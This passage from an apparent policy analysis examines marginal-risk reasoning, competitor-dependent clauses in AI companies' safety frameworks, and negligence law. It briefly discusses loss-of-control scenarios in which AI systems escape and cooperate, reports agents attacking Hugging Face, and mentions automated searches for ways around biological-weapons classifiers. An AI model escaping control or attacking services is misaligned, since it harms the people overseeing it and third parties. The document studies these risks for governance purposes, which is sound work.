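Rating models one at a time cannot show how much each adds to the risk, because a model that never produces anything harmful may supply the skill that a careless rival's model lacks. But the strong models in the experiment kept all their safeguards, which did not help, so a company could cite the result as evidence that its refusals do less good than it thought. Either way, the company would need to test its new model in combination with the other models available and repeat the tests as rivals release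 new ones, as Jones and colleagues recommend.

### Accidents and loss of control

The case for matching a careless rival's safety margins assumes that attackers will look for whichever model will help them. It doesn't apply to people harmed by accident, who aren't looking for a dangerous model.

Suppose two chatbots have 10 million users each. One gives dangerous health advice to one user in 100,000 each year, and the other, which has better safeguards, to one in a million. Together they give such advice to 110 people a year. If the safer company weakens its safeguards to match its rival, the number rises to 200. Strict safeguards may drive some users to the riskier chatbot, but even if a tenth of the safer company's users switched, the total would be only 119.

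Williams and colleagues make the same point about other harms that grow with the number of users, such as harm to mental health. Lowering a safeguard in response to a competitor could also increase a company's legal liability, because the company had already recognised the risk.

In loss-of-control scenarios, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, each dangerous system adds its own chance of disaster. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that these scenarios have no real baseline, since the risk doesn't exist in a world without AI. If each model independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding a second model nearly doubles the total chance of at least one catastrophe, and five models bring it to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Escaped systems might also cooperate, which would raise the total further.

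The models are probably not independent. Companies use similar technology, so if one model is safe, the others are more likely to be safe too. If all five either fail together or not at all, the total risk stays at 1%. The true figure probably lies between 1% and 4.9%, unless the systems make each other more dangerous.

A reader's reply to *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong that attacks the concept, gives a more extreme case. In it, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has only a 10% chance of being safe. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%. A third raises it to 89.3%, so the third developer's marginal risk is under three percentage points. The post's author accepted the arithmetic and amended the argument. But the example also shows a serious weakness in marginal risk as a test for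 release. The more likely its rivals are to cause a disaster, the less risk a company adds, so its release can pass the test even when the total danger is very high.

### How small increases add up

A company could accept all these points and still say that its next release adds only a little risk. Whether small increases add up to a large one depends on the baseline used to measure them. In the illustrative table below, the first model has a risk of 1, companies take turns releasing models, and each uses its full allowance.

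| Rule for each new model | After 1 release | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% riskier than the last rival model | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.63 | 2.65 |
| At most 0.05 riskier than the last rival model | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| At most 5% riskier than the first model | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| No riskier than the last rival model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After twenty releases, the moving baseline allows 2.65 times the original risk, while the fixed one never allows more than 1.05 times. Setting the allowed increase as an absolute amount rather than a percentage slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Risk grows without limit only if the baseline moves with each release, the rule allows some increase each time, and companies keep using the allowance. Companies might not always use it, since some releases will make models safer.

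A company can also get around a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. If the limit is 5% and it wants to release a model 20% riskier than its rival's, four updates in a row are enough, because 1.05⁴ is about 1.22. *marginal risk is bs* points out that the number of companies also matters. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, a pace that would more than triple it in a year.

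Some companies have promised to stay somewhat safer than the rival whose conduct they cite. If they judge the rival accurately, this prevents the growth shown in the table, because no company that keeps the promise can become the riskiest. But it lets the most careless company set the level of risk that everyone else may accept. If a newcomer releases a model with 10 times the normal risk, two established companies that aim to be 5% safer than their riskiest rival may go up to 9.5 times the normal risk.

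Recovery is slow even if the newcomer withdraws its model the next day, because each established company can now point to the other, which is still at 9.5, and wait for it to improve. If each new model is 5% safer than the other company's latest, they need 44 releases between them to return to normal, although the newcomer's release gave them a reason to raise their risk in one step. A promise to restore the original safeguards by a set date would end this, as would an agreement between the two companies not to cite each other.

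### A principle from the railways

Marginal risk is an established idea in other industries. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), which is best known from the railways. It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

GAMAB, in the last row of the table, also uses a moving baseline, but it allows no increase in risk, so the baseline can only stay level or improve. If a railway introduces a safer signalling system, later systems have to match it. A rule like this would ratchet risk downward, provided that regulators measure it accurately. If they repeatedly overlooked a 5% increase, the risk would grow exactly as in the top row.

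GAMAB is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. A new train usually replaces an old one, but a new AI model adds to those already in use, so total risk can rise even if no model is riskier than the last. Railways also have long accident records that regulators can use to compare systems, while AI companies have to estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened.

In safety-critical industries, a rival's poor record doesn't normally excuse weak safety measures. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They found similar reasoning in biosecurity, where officials may see little added risk in one more laboratory working on a virus that several already study, but those laboratories are strictly supervised. *marginal risk is bs* argues against such reasoning with the example of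 a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of a second laboratory with equally poor security does not make the first one's conduct acceptable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), describes the goal of established risk management as eliminating a risk or reducing it to an acceptable level. Safety standards define that risk by the likelihood and severity of harm to people, so a company that is slightly safer than a reckless rival has not shown that its own risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining acceptable risk partly because the company can justify deployment by comparing its risk with competitors'. Every company in that evaluation scored below 25% on stating its risk tolerance in terms that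 outsiders could check.

### Why the industry still uses marginal risk

The companies know about the compounding problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warned of "risk creep" in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Risk creep occurs when many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a great deal. The Forum also noted that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

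The Forum nevertheless saw problems with a fixed baseline, such as the state of the world in 2023. A company that kept to it could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and might be unable to keep to it for long without industry-wide or international standards. A fixed baseline also misses changes unrelated to AI. If a new laboratory technique makes a dangerous experiment much easier, a test that compares today's novices using AI with novices in 2023 will overstate the model's effect.

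Changes in the world are a good reason to update the baseline, but they don't justify adding rivals' models to it. A company could repeat its test each year with a comparison group that has all current tools except AI. The disadvantage of falling behind may be real, and it explains why a company would want to match its rivals, but it doesn't make the resulting model any safer.

In June 2025 Anthropic combined the two approaches. It compared a model's dangers before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, and considered rivals' conduct only when deciding which safeguards to require. The public could see how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, even if a competitor's behaviour had influenced which ones Anthropic required.

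The Forum suggested that developers could commit to safety standards as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check. This resembles GAMAB without a regulator. It should prevent risk creep among companies that keep the commitment, and the shared information would reduce mistakes about rivals. But if the baseline falls because another developer releases a dangerous model, companies can lower their safeguards and still keep the commitment. Using the strictest standard the industry has already reached would prevent this, although a company that had set an unusually high standard might then regret it.

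## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Several companies' frontier safety frameworks include clauses that let them change their safeguards or commitments because of what other developers do. A manager who wants to match a careless rival can then cite the company's own policy.

Most clauses that make a company's safety policy depend on what competitors do appeared between October 2024 and April 2025, when Anthropic widened a narrow exception and five other companies adopted their own clauses.

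### Anthropic's exception widens

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, with an exception for an "extreme emergency". The company might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic promised to do this only in consultation with government authorities. An ordinary competitor with a weak misuse classifier could not have triggered the exception.

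Version 2.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from October 2024, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards in response to an ordinary competitor. The clause applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The policy reasoned that Anthropic would then be adding only a small amount of risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate them. The clause set no minimum for the safeguards, and it was still in version 2.2, from May 2025.

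### OpenAI's conditions

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, had no clause about competitors. The second version, published in April 2025, added one. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

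The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot block a decision. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The clause also covers Critical models, for which OpenAI's normal rule is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were, but they don't apply when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In those reviews, the group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those models are protected. It could therefore accept a slightly weaker safeguard because similar models are already available, without anyone invoking the clause or announcing anything. OpenAI may intend the comparison only as background, but the framework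 doesn't limit how much weight the group can give it.

Rivals have less influence on whether OpenAI considers a model dangerous. For biology, it compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release cannot make a new model look safer.

In 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It has no clause that depends on what competitors do. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI promises not to deploy it without further safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* remains in effect, so if OpenAI lowered a safeguard under the 2025 clause, it would still have to satisfy the newer document for the models that document covers. This may constrain OpenAI, but the company itself judges which risks are acceptable.

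### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind did not mention rivals in its first framework, published in May 2024. In version 2.0, published in February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. That condition could fail if other companies did not adopt such protocols, even if no rival released anything dangerous.

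The company removed that line in version 3.0, published in September 2025, as Williams and colleagues report. The remaining language was mainly about security, meaning protection of the model's weights from theft. Google DeepMind might lower the security it recommended for a model if that model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Security is probably where such a clause is easiest to justify, because nobody needs to steal a model no better than one they can download. But a rival's model can be publicly available through a website while its weights stay secret. In that case, a thief who stole Google's weights would gain something new, an unprotected copy. Google DeepMind has since published version 3.1, so the wording may have changed again.

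Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published their first frameworks in February 2025, consider existing models at an earlier stage, when they decide whether their own model is dangerous. Microsoft takes into account the open-weight models already available. Amazon asks how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, and those tools may include other models.

Meta's definition goes furthest. A model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival each develop a model that would let terrorists carry out the same attack. Meta's model would not be critical, because the terrorists could use the rival's instead. If the rival used the same definition, its model would not be critical either. Both companies could release their models, even though the attack would be impossible if neither did. Williams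 and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

A company that judges danger relative to competitors' models never has to decide to lower a safeguard or announce a change, because a rival's release keeps the company's own model below the threshold that would have required the safeguard.

xAI also had a framework by October 2025, but Williams and colleagues did not include it among the companies that refer to competitors' models.

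### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.0 (2026). The old policy publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies do not.

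Anthropic's own commitments on help with known biological or chemical weapons differ little from what it recommends for the industry. It promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers, access controls and security measures, and expects these to meet that recommendation.

For AI that could automate AI research, the recommendation differs greatly from Anthropic's own plan. The recommendation calls for a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, systematically test its models' behaviour, and publish a report with at least one outside reviewer. The company expects to lead the industry in reducing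 risk but does not guarantee how safe such a model will be.

The company also promised a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says it will grade itself against but does not consider hard commitments. By its own assessment, it has met at least one of these goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that by 6 October, almost three months before the target date, the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. The goal was for the system to match what participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, could find together.

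If Anthropic concludes that the industry is creating a high level of risk, it can still justify going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals would create much of that risk anyway. It must then publish a comparison with competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. If the comparison plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors.

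The table compares this provision with the three main earlier ones. The entries for Google DeepMind and the older Anthropic policy describe only the clauses.

| | Anthropic 2.0–2.2 (2024–25) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Similar public models have weaker security | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic cites rivals' risk to justify going ahead |
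| Who decides | Nobody named | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Nobody named | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; board and Trust too if the comparison plays a major role |
| Evidence | No standard stated | Rigorous confirmation, and no meaningful increase in overall risk | No standard stated | Written comparison with rivals' capabilities and safeguards |
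| Announcement | Acknowledge the overall risk | Acknowledge the change | None required | Public risk report, possibly redacted |
| Floor | None | More protective than the rival | None | Existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons |

Version 3.0 is stricter than its predecessor in one respect, because the 2024 clause would have let Anthropic weaken even its biological safeguards if a rival had none. In explaining the change, Anthropic describes the previous policy as a commitment to reduce risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, but since 2024 that policy had included an exception that depended on what rivals did.

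### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the technology for the better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also blamed governments for prioritising competitiveness and economic growth, and said safety had gained little traction at the US federal level, Firstpost reports.

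Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped develop the idea of such policies, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies. He had hoped that if governments became serious about AI risk, they would treat the companies' practices as a minimum for regulation. Otherwise, the voluntary policies might be the best anyone could get. Another aim was to spread common knowledge about which capabilities were dangerous.

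Readers disputed this history in the LessWrong comments on the same post. An earlier essay had described a commitment to delay development, if necessary, until the right safeguards were in place. One commenter thought it would be odd if this had secretly meant "unless other groups are also not delaying". But the essay had also warned that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone, leaving only responsible companies to follow them. Karnofsky may well be right about what the policy's designers wanted, but the public had reason to expect more, because Anthropic opened version 2.2 with the commitment and put the exception on page 13.

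Anthropic also wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models would need, and that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. For these reasons, it would probably have rewritten parts of the policy even without rivals.

### Commitments that pull upward

Version 3.0 also contains clauses that respond to careful competitors. Anthropic made three commitments in an appendix:

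- If it has a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary.
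- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These clauses are unusual among those described here because a rival's caution can oblige Anthropic to be more careful. If several companies adopted them, each could raise its standards knowing that the others would follow.

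The first two commitments will rarely apply, however. American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of a lead. The second commitment depends on all the relevant competitors, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there are four competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of making a convincing public case for its safety, there is only a 41% chance that all four will do so.

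Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell whether a scenario applies. It has to respond to rivals' extra caution only if it has "strong evidence" of it, and such caution often goes unnoticed. But to cite rivals' risk as a reason for going ahead, it only has to describe what it knows about them. Uncertainty therefore tends to leave the company free to continue, although approval by the board and the Trust provides some protection.

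Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026 it added that it might pause even where none of the three commitments applied, and called this a clarification. The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. This is weaker than a promise, but Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model by six weeks was consistent with it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

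The July revision also made the first two commitments harder to trigger. Both apply only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Critics were then accusing the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself, so that part may have been this threshold. If it was, the two commitments could now apply.

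### Rivals that have acted and rivals that might

OpenAI's clause requires a rival to have built or released an unprotected model. Anthropic's 2024 clause also applied if a rival was "on track" to pass a threshold imminently. This difference strongly affects whether a clause can start a decline in safety margins.

Suppose five companies all have OpenAI's clause and all follow it. None of them can use it until some company lowers its safeguards first, so the clause can only spread a decline that has already begun.

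Now suppose that each of the five will lower its safeguards if it thinks there is a better than even chance that at least one of its four rivals will. Each believes that any given rival has only a 20% chance of doing so. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the four will is 59%. All five companies therefore lower their safeguards, although each thought that any given rival would probably keep its own. Afterwards, each can point to the other four as proof that it was right. Anthropic's wording required more than a guess about the odds, but outsiders would have had trouble checking what the company expected.

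A company has little reason to lower a safeguard based on a forecast of what a rival will release. It can relax a classifier quickly, so it loses little by waiting for the release. But a company that pauses loses ground from the first day if its rivals continue, so it has to predict what they will do when deciding whether to pause.

This may explain why Anthropic justified version 3.0 with a forecast. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused and careless ones raced ahead, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. That sentence was still in the policy in July. Anthropic therefore gave up its promise because of what competitors might do, although no competitor's release had forced it to.

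### Who sets the pace and who sets the standard

Critics such as Williams and colleagues answer that clauses tying a company's safeguards to its competitors' behavior let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. A reckless rival endangers its own users and the people they attack even if other companies keep their safeguards. If a careful company lowers its safeguards in response, its model becomes more dangerous too.

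This is a strong objection to lowering safeguards, and OpenAI's requirement to remain safer than the rival only partly answers it. The objection is weaker against version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in which Anthropic promises to keep its existing biological protections and mainly gives up its promise to stop.

It is harder to decide whether a careful company should stop. Anthropic's argument depends on rivals continuing at the same speed when it pauses, and on its presence at the frontier making the world safer. In Tan's race model, rivals speed up whether or not the company pauses, but in Gan's they slow down when it does. Nobody has measured how real rivals respond.

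The second point depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stopped for two years would probably lose much of its influence and its access to the most advanced models for research, but one that stopped for six weeks would lose very little of either. Anthropic's delays in 2026 suggest that it can pause briefly without losing much while its rivals continue. Its argument is therefore a much better reason for refusing to promise an open-ended pause than for dropping any firm promise to pause. Anthropic could, for instance, have promised to wait up to three months for missing safeguards, whatever its rivals did.

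Critics also objected to the new policy's reliance on judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up hard commitments and would instead make arguments it found reasonable. He still thought it more honest to abandon a commitment openly than to break it quietly. Researchers at GovAI, which published the brief by Williams and colleagues, likewise preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

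That worry seems justified, because Anthropic published the first policy of this kind and had a reputation for caution. A rival that drops a similar promise can now say that even Anthropic found its own unworkable.

A promise that a company might break can still be useful. Executives would have to tell the public and their staff that they were breaking it, which gives employees who favour caution something to cite. But a firm rule to stop at a threshold also gives executives a reason to decide that a model has not reached it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous and release it anyway, so it has less reason to play down the danger. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much outsiders can see of the company's tests.

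Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, revived the dispute in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists Calvin's complaints, which included the loss of the unilateral commitments and a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin also criticised Anthropic's separate document for complying with frontier AI laws, which he said contained no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biological content aggressively. The two lists are compatible, because a company can make large sacrifices for safety without being willing to commit to them in advance.

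### Whether anyone has used a clause

No company appears to have announced that it lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI spent the second half of 2026 adding requirements after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz reports that in October METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. If the risk was low, Anthropic did not need to cite its competitors to justify a high one.

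OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment publicly and Anthropic has to explain its reasoning in a report, so the lack of announcements is more informative about them than about Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Those four can compare their models with others as part of an ordinary assessment, and outsiders might never learn that the comparison had changed the result.

A company can also avoid a clause's conditions by rewriting its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy because of what rivals might do. Invoking its 2024 clause instead would have required it to show that a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, the board must approve any further change in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the change by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's leadership can change the *Preparedness Framework*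 after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Neither company has to produce evidence about its competitors to change its policy.

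## Legal standards of care based on industry practice

If an AI model contributes to a disaster and the victims sue for negligence, the court will ask whether the developer took reasonable care, whatever its own safety policy allowed. The level of caution the law requires is called the standard of care, and a firm that falls below it and causes harm is negligent. Judges and juries decide that level partly by looking at custom, meaning what firms in the same business usually do. If custom alone decided the standard, developers could lower it by all cutting their testing.

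### Railways, tugboats and doctors

American courts decided early that custom does not determine whether conduct is negligent. In 1899 a conductor on the Texas and Pacific Railway sent a brakeman, Behymer, onto freight car roofs that everybody knew were icy. The train stopped with a jerk, and he fell between the cars. The company argued that its liability depended on whether the crew had handled the train in the usual way. Holmes (1903), writing for the US Supreme Court in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*, rejected this argument. He wrote that what people usually do "may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence sets the standard whether or not they usually meet it. Some jerking is normal on a freight train, but a jury could still expect a gentle stop when men were standing on ice.

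The best-known case on the subject concerns two tugs that each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs partly responsible because they had no working radio receivers. The crews had brought their own sets, which were out of order. With working radios, the masters would have heard the forecast and sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, as four other tows did.

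Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" (quoted in Whitney, *The T.J. Hooper*). Courts must ultimately decide what care the law requires, and some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone else does the same.

Hand found no custom either way on radios. One company equipped its tugs with them, and the others left it to their crews. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes the tugs as following common practice, as retellings of the case often do. Hand wrote that when some firms had thought a device necessary, the court could at least say that "they were right, and the others too slack". The decision is therefore narrower than the famous passage, but it may be more useful against AI companies. If one developer out of five uses a cheap and reliable safeguard,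 a court can treat that choice as evidence against the other four.

The modern rule follows Holmes and Hand. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, which Open Casebook quotes, a firm's compliance with custom is evidence that it was not negligent, but a jury can still find that it was. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes the Restatement, which courts often follow but don't have to.

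Doctors have had much more protection. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, found that courts hearing malpractice cases almost always deferred to the profession, so doctors who followed custom were almost never liable. A court could even exclude evidence that the customary treatment didn't work. A rare exception was *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held an eye doctor liable for not testing a young patient for glaucoma. Expert witnesses had agreed that the profession did not require the test for patients under 40, only one in 25,000 of whom had the disease. A later study suggested that the witnesses were wrong, because many eye doctors were already testing younger patients. Courts can therefore misjudge custom even in an old and well-studied profession, and AI companies' testing is much harder for outsiders to see.

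The deference to doctors is weakening. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a new restatement for malpractice. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* describes it as informed, but not determined, by customary practice. Juries may sometimes override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards. But according to the abstract reprinted in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), states can adopt the change when they like or not at all, and many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

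AI developers could ask for the same deference because they understand their models better than any judge, but the usual academic defence of custom gives them little support. Gibson explains that Richard Posner and Richard Epstein argue for following custom in disputes between parties who chose to deal with each other, because people learn through repeated dealings to take account of each other's interests. This reasoning applies to a developer and its business customers, but not to a person infected with an engineered virus, who never dealt with the developer and had no influence on the industry's customs.

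### Weighing the cost of a safeguard

If custom isn't decisive, a court needs another way to decide how much care is enough. Hand suggested one in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), fifteen years after the tugboat case. A barge broke loose in wartime New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he would have found the leak, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

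Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner is negligent if it omits a precaution when *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Precautions rarely eliminate a danger, so it is more useful to compare the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons would cost a developer $20 million a year in computing, engineering and lost customers. Without it, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses the model in an attack causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. The classifier would stop 60% of such attacks, preventing $60 million of expected harm. Since that is three times its cost, a developer that leaves it out is negligent.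 The comparison doesn't include what rivals do, so the developer is negligent even if no other company uses a classifier.

Rivals can still affect the result, because the classifier prevents less harm if blocked attackers can switch to an unprotected model.

| Blocked attackers who switch and succeed | Expected harm prevented | Cost of the classifier | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $20 million | Yes |
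| Half | $30 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Four-fifths | $12 million | $20 million | No |

This is the marginal-risk argument in legal form. It is better than an appeal to custom because the developer has to show that attackers would switch. In this example, the developer has to show that more than two-thirds would.

The test also depends on an unknown probability. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the classifier would prevent only $6 million of expected harm, and the developer could leave it out under the test. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. A jury that cannot choose between their estimates may well fall back on what other companies do, so custom is likely to matter most for rare catastrophes, where it is least reliable.

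Hand left some room for custom. He thought that if attendants in the harbour customarily went ashore at night, custom should probably control that question, and he decided only that somebody should have been aboard during working hours. *Sleight of Hand*, a law review article, objects to treating his formula as the definition of negligence. It accepts that considering costs and probabilities is often sensible, but denies that due care in American law simply means passing the test. A jury may also think that some risks to strangers are wrong to impose even when preventing them is expensive.

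### State of the art

Injured people can also sue over a defective product, and the dispute is then often about the "state of the art". American courts have used this phrase for at least three things: the industry's custom, the safest technology in commercial use, and the limit of scientific knowledge. Suppose four of five developers test a model for 5 weeks and the fifth for 10, while researchers have published a better test that no company uses. A company that tests for 5 weeks would meet only the first definition.

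In many American design-defect cases, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A safer product already on the market is good evidence of that. If every developer dropped a safeguard, claimants would lose this evidence, although they could still point to older models that had the safeguard or call an expert to explain how it would work. Industry practice therefore affects how easily a claimant can prove a defect, even where it isn't the legal test.

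Courts also have to decide whether software is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product-liability claims over a chatbot app to go ahead after a teenager's suicide, treating the app as a product for some of the claims. The ruling did not establish how much care the company owed, because at that early stage the judge considered only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

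The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Knowledge from the period in which the manufacturer still controlled the product also counts, which matters for a model that the developer keeps updating. Member states may remove this development-risk defence.

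An industry gains little from this defence if all its members fall behind together. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the same defence in the older directive refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not to the practices and safety standards of the manufacturer's industry. If every developer stopped running a published test that reveals a danger, the defence would still fail because the test would remain accessible. Rivals can still have some influence on liability under the directive, however. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, and a court judges defectiveness partly by the safety the public is entitled to expect, which might fall if every product became less safe.

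Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in early 2025. Claims based on a developer's carelessness therefore still fall mostly under national law.

The EU AI Act directly regulates developers and imposes extra duties on those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. A company that only matches its competitors would not necessarily meet that standard.

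The Code treats comparisons with rivals differently for security and safety. Williams and colleagues conclude that it permits them for security when the other model has open weights, which is narrower than Google DeepMind's clause covering any publicly available model. For safety measures, such as misuse classifiers, they find it unclear whether a company may rely on a competitor's weaker protections. The Code does reduce some duties for a model that is at least as safe as a reference model, but only if the company knows enough about the reference model and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable, so a careless rival's model should not qualify as a reference.

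### Statutes that refer to industry practice

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law requires them to describe their approach, so a developer could comply by explaining why it departs from a best practice. One company's refusal to adopt a safeguard may also be enough to prevent a consensus in a field with only a few leading firms. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework.

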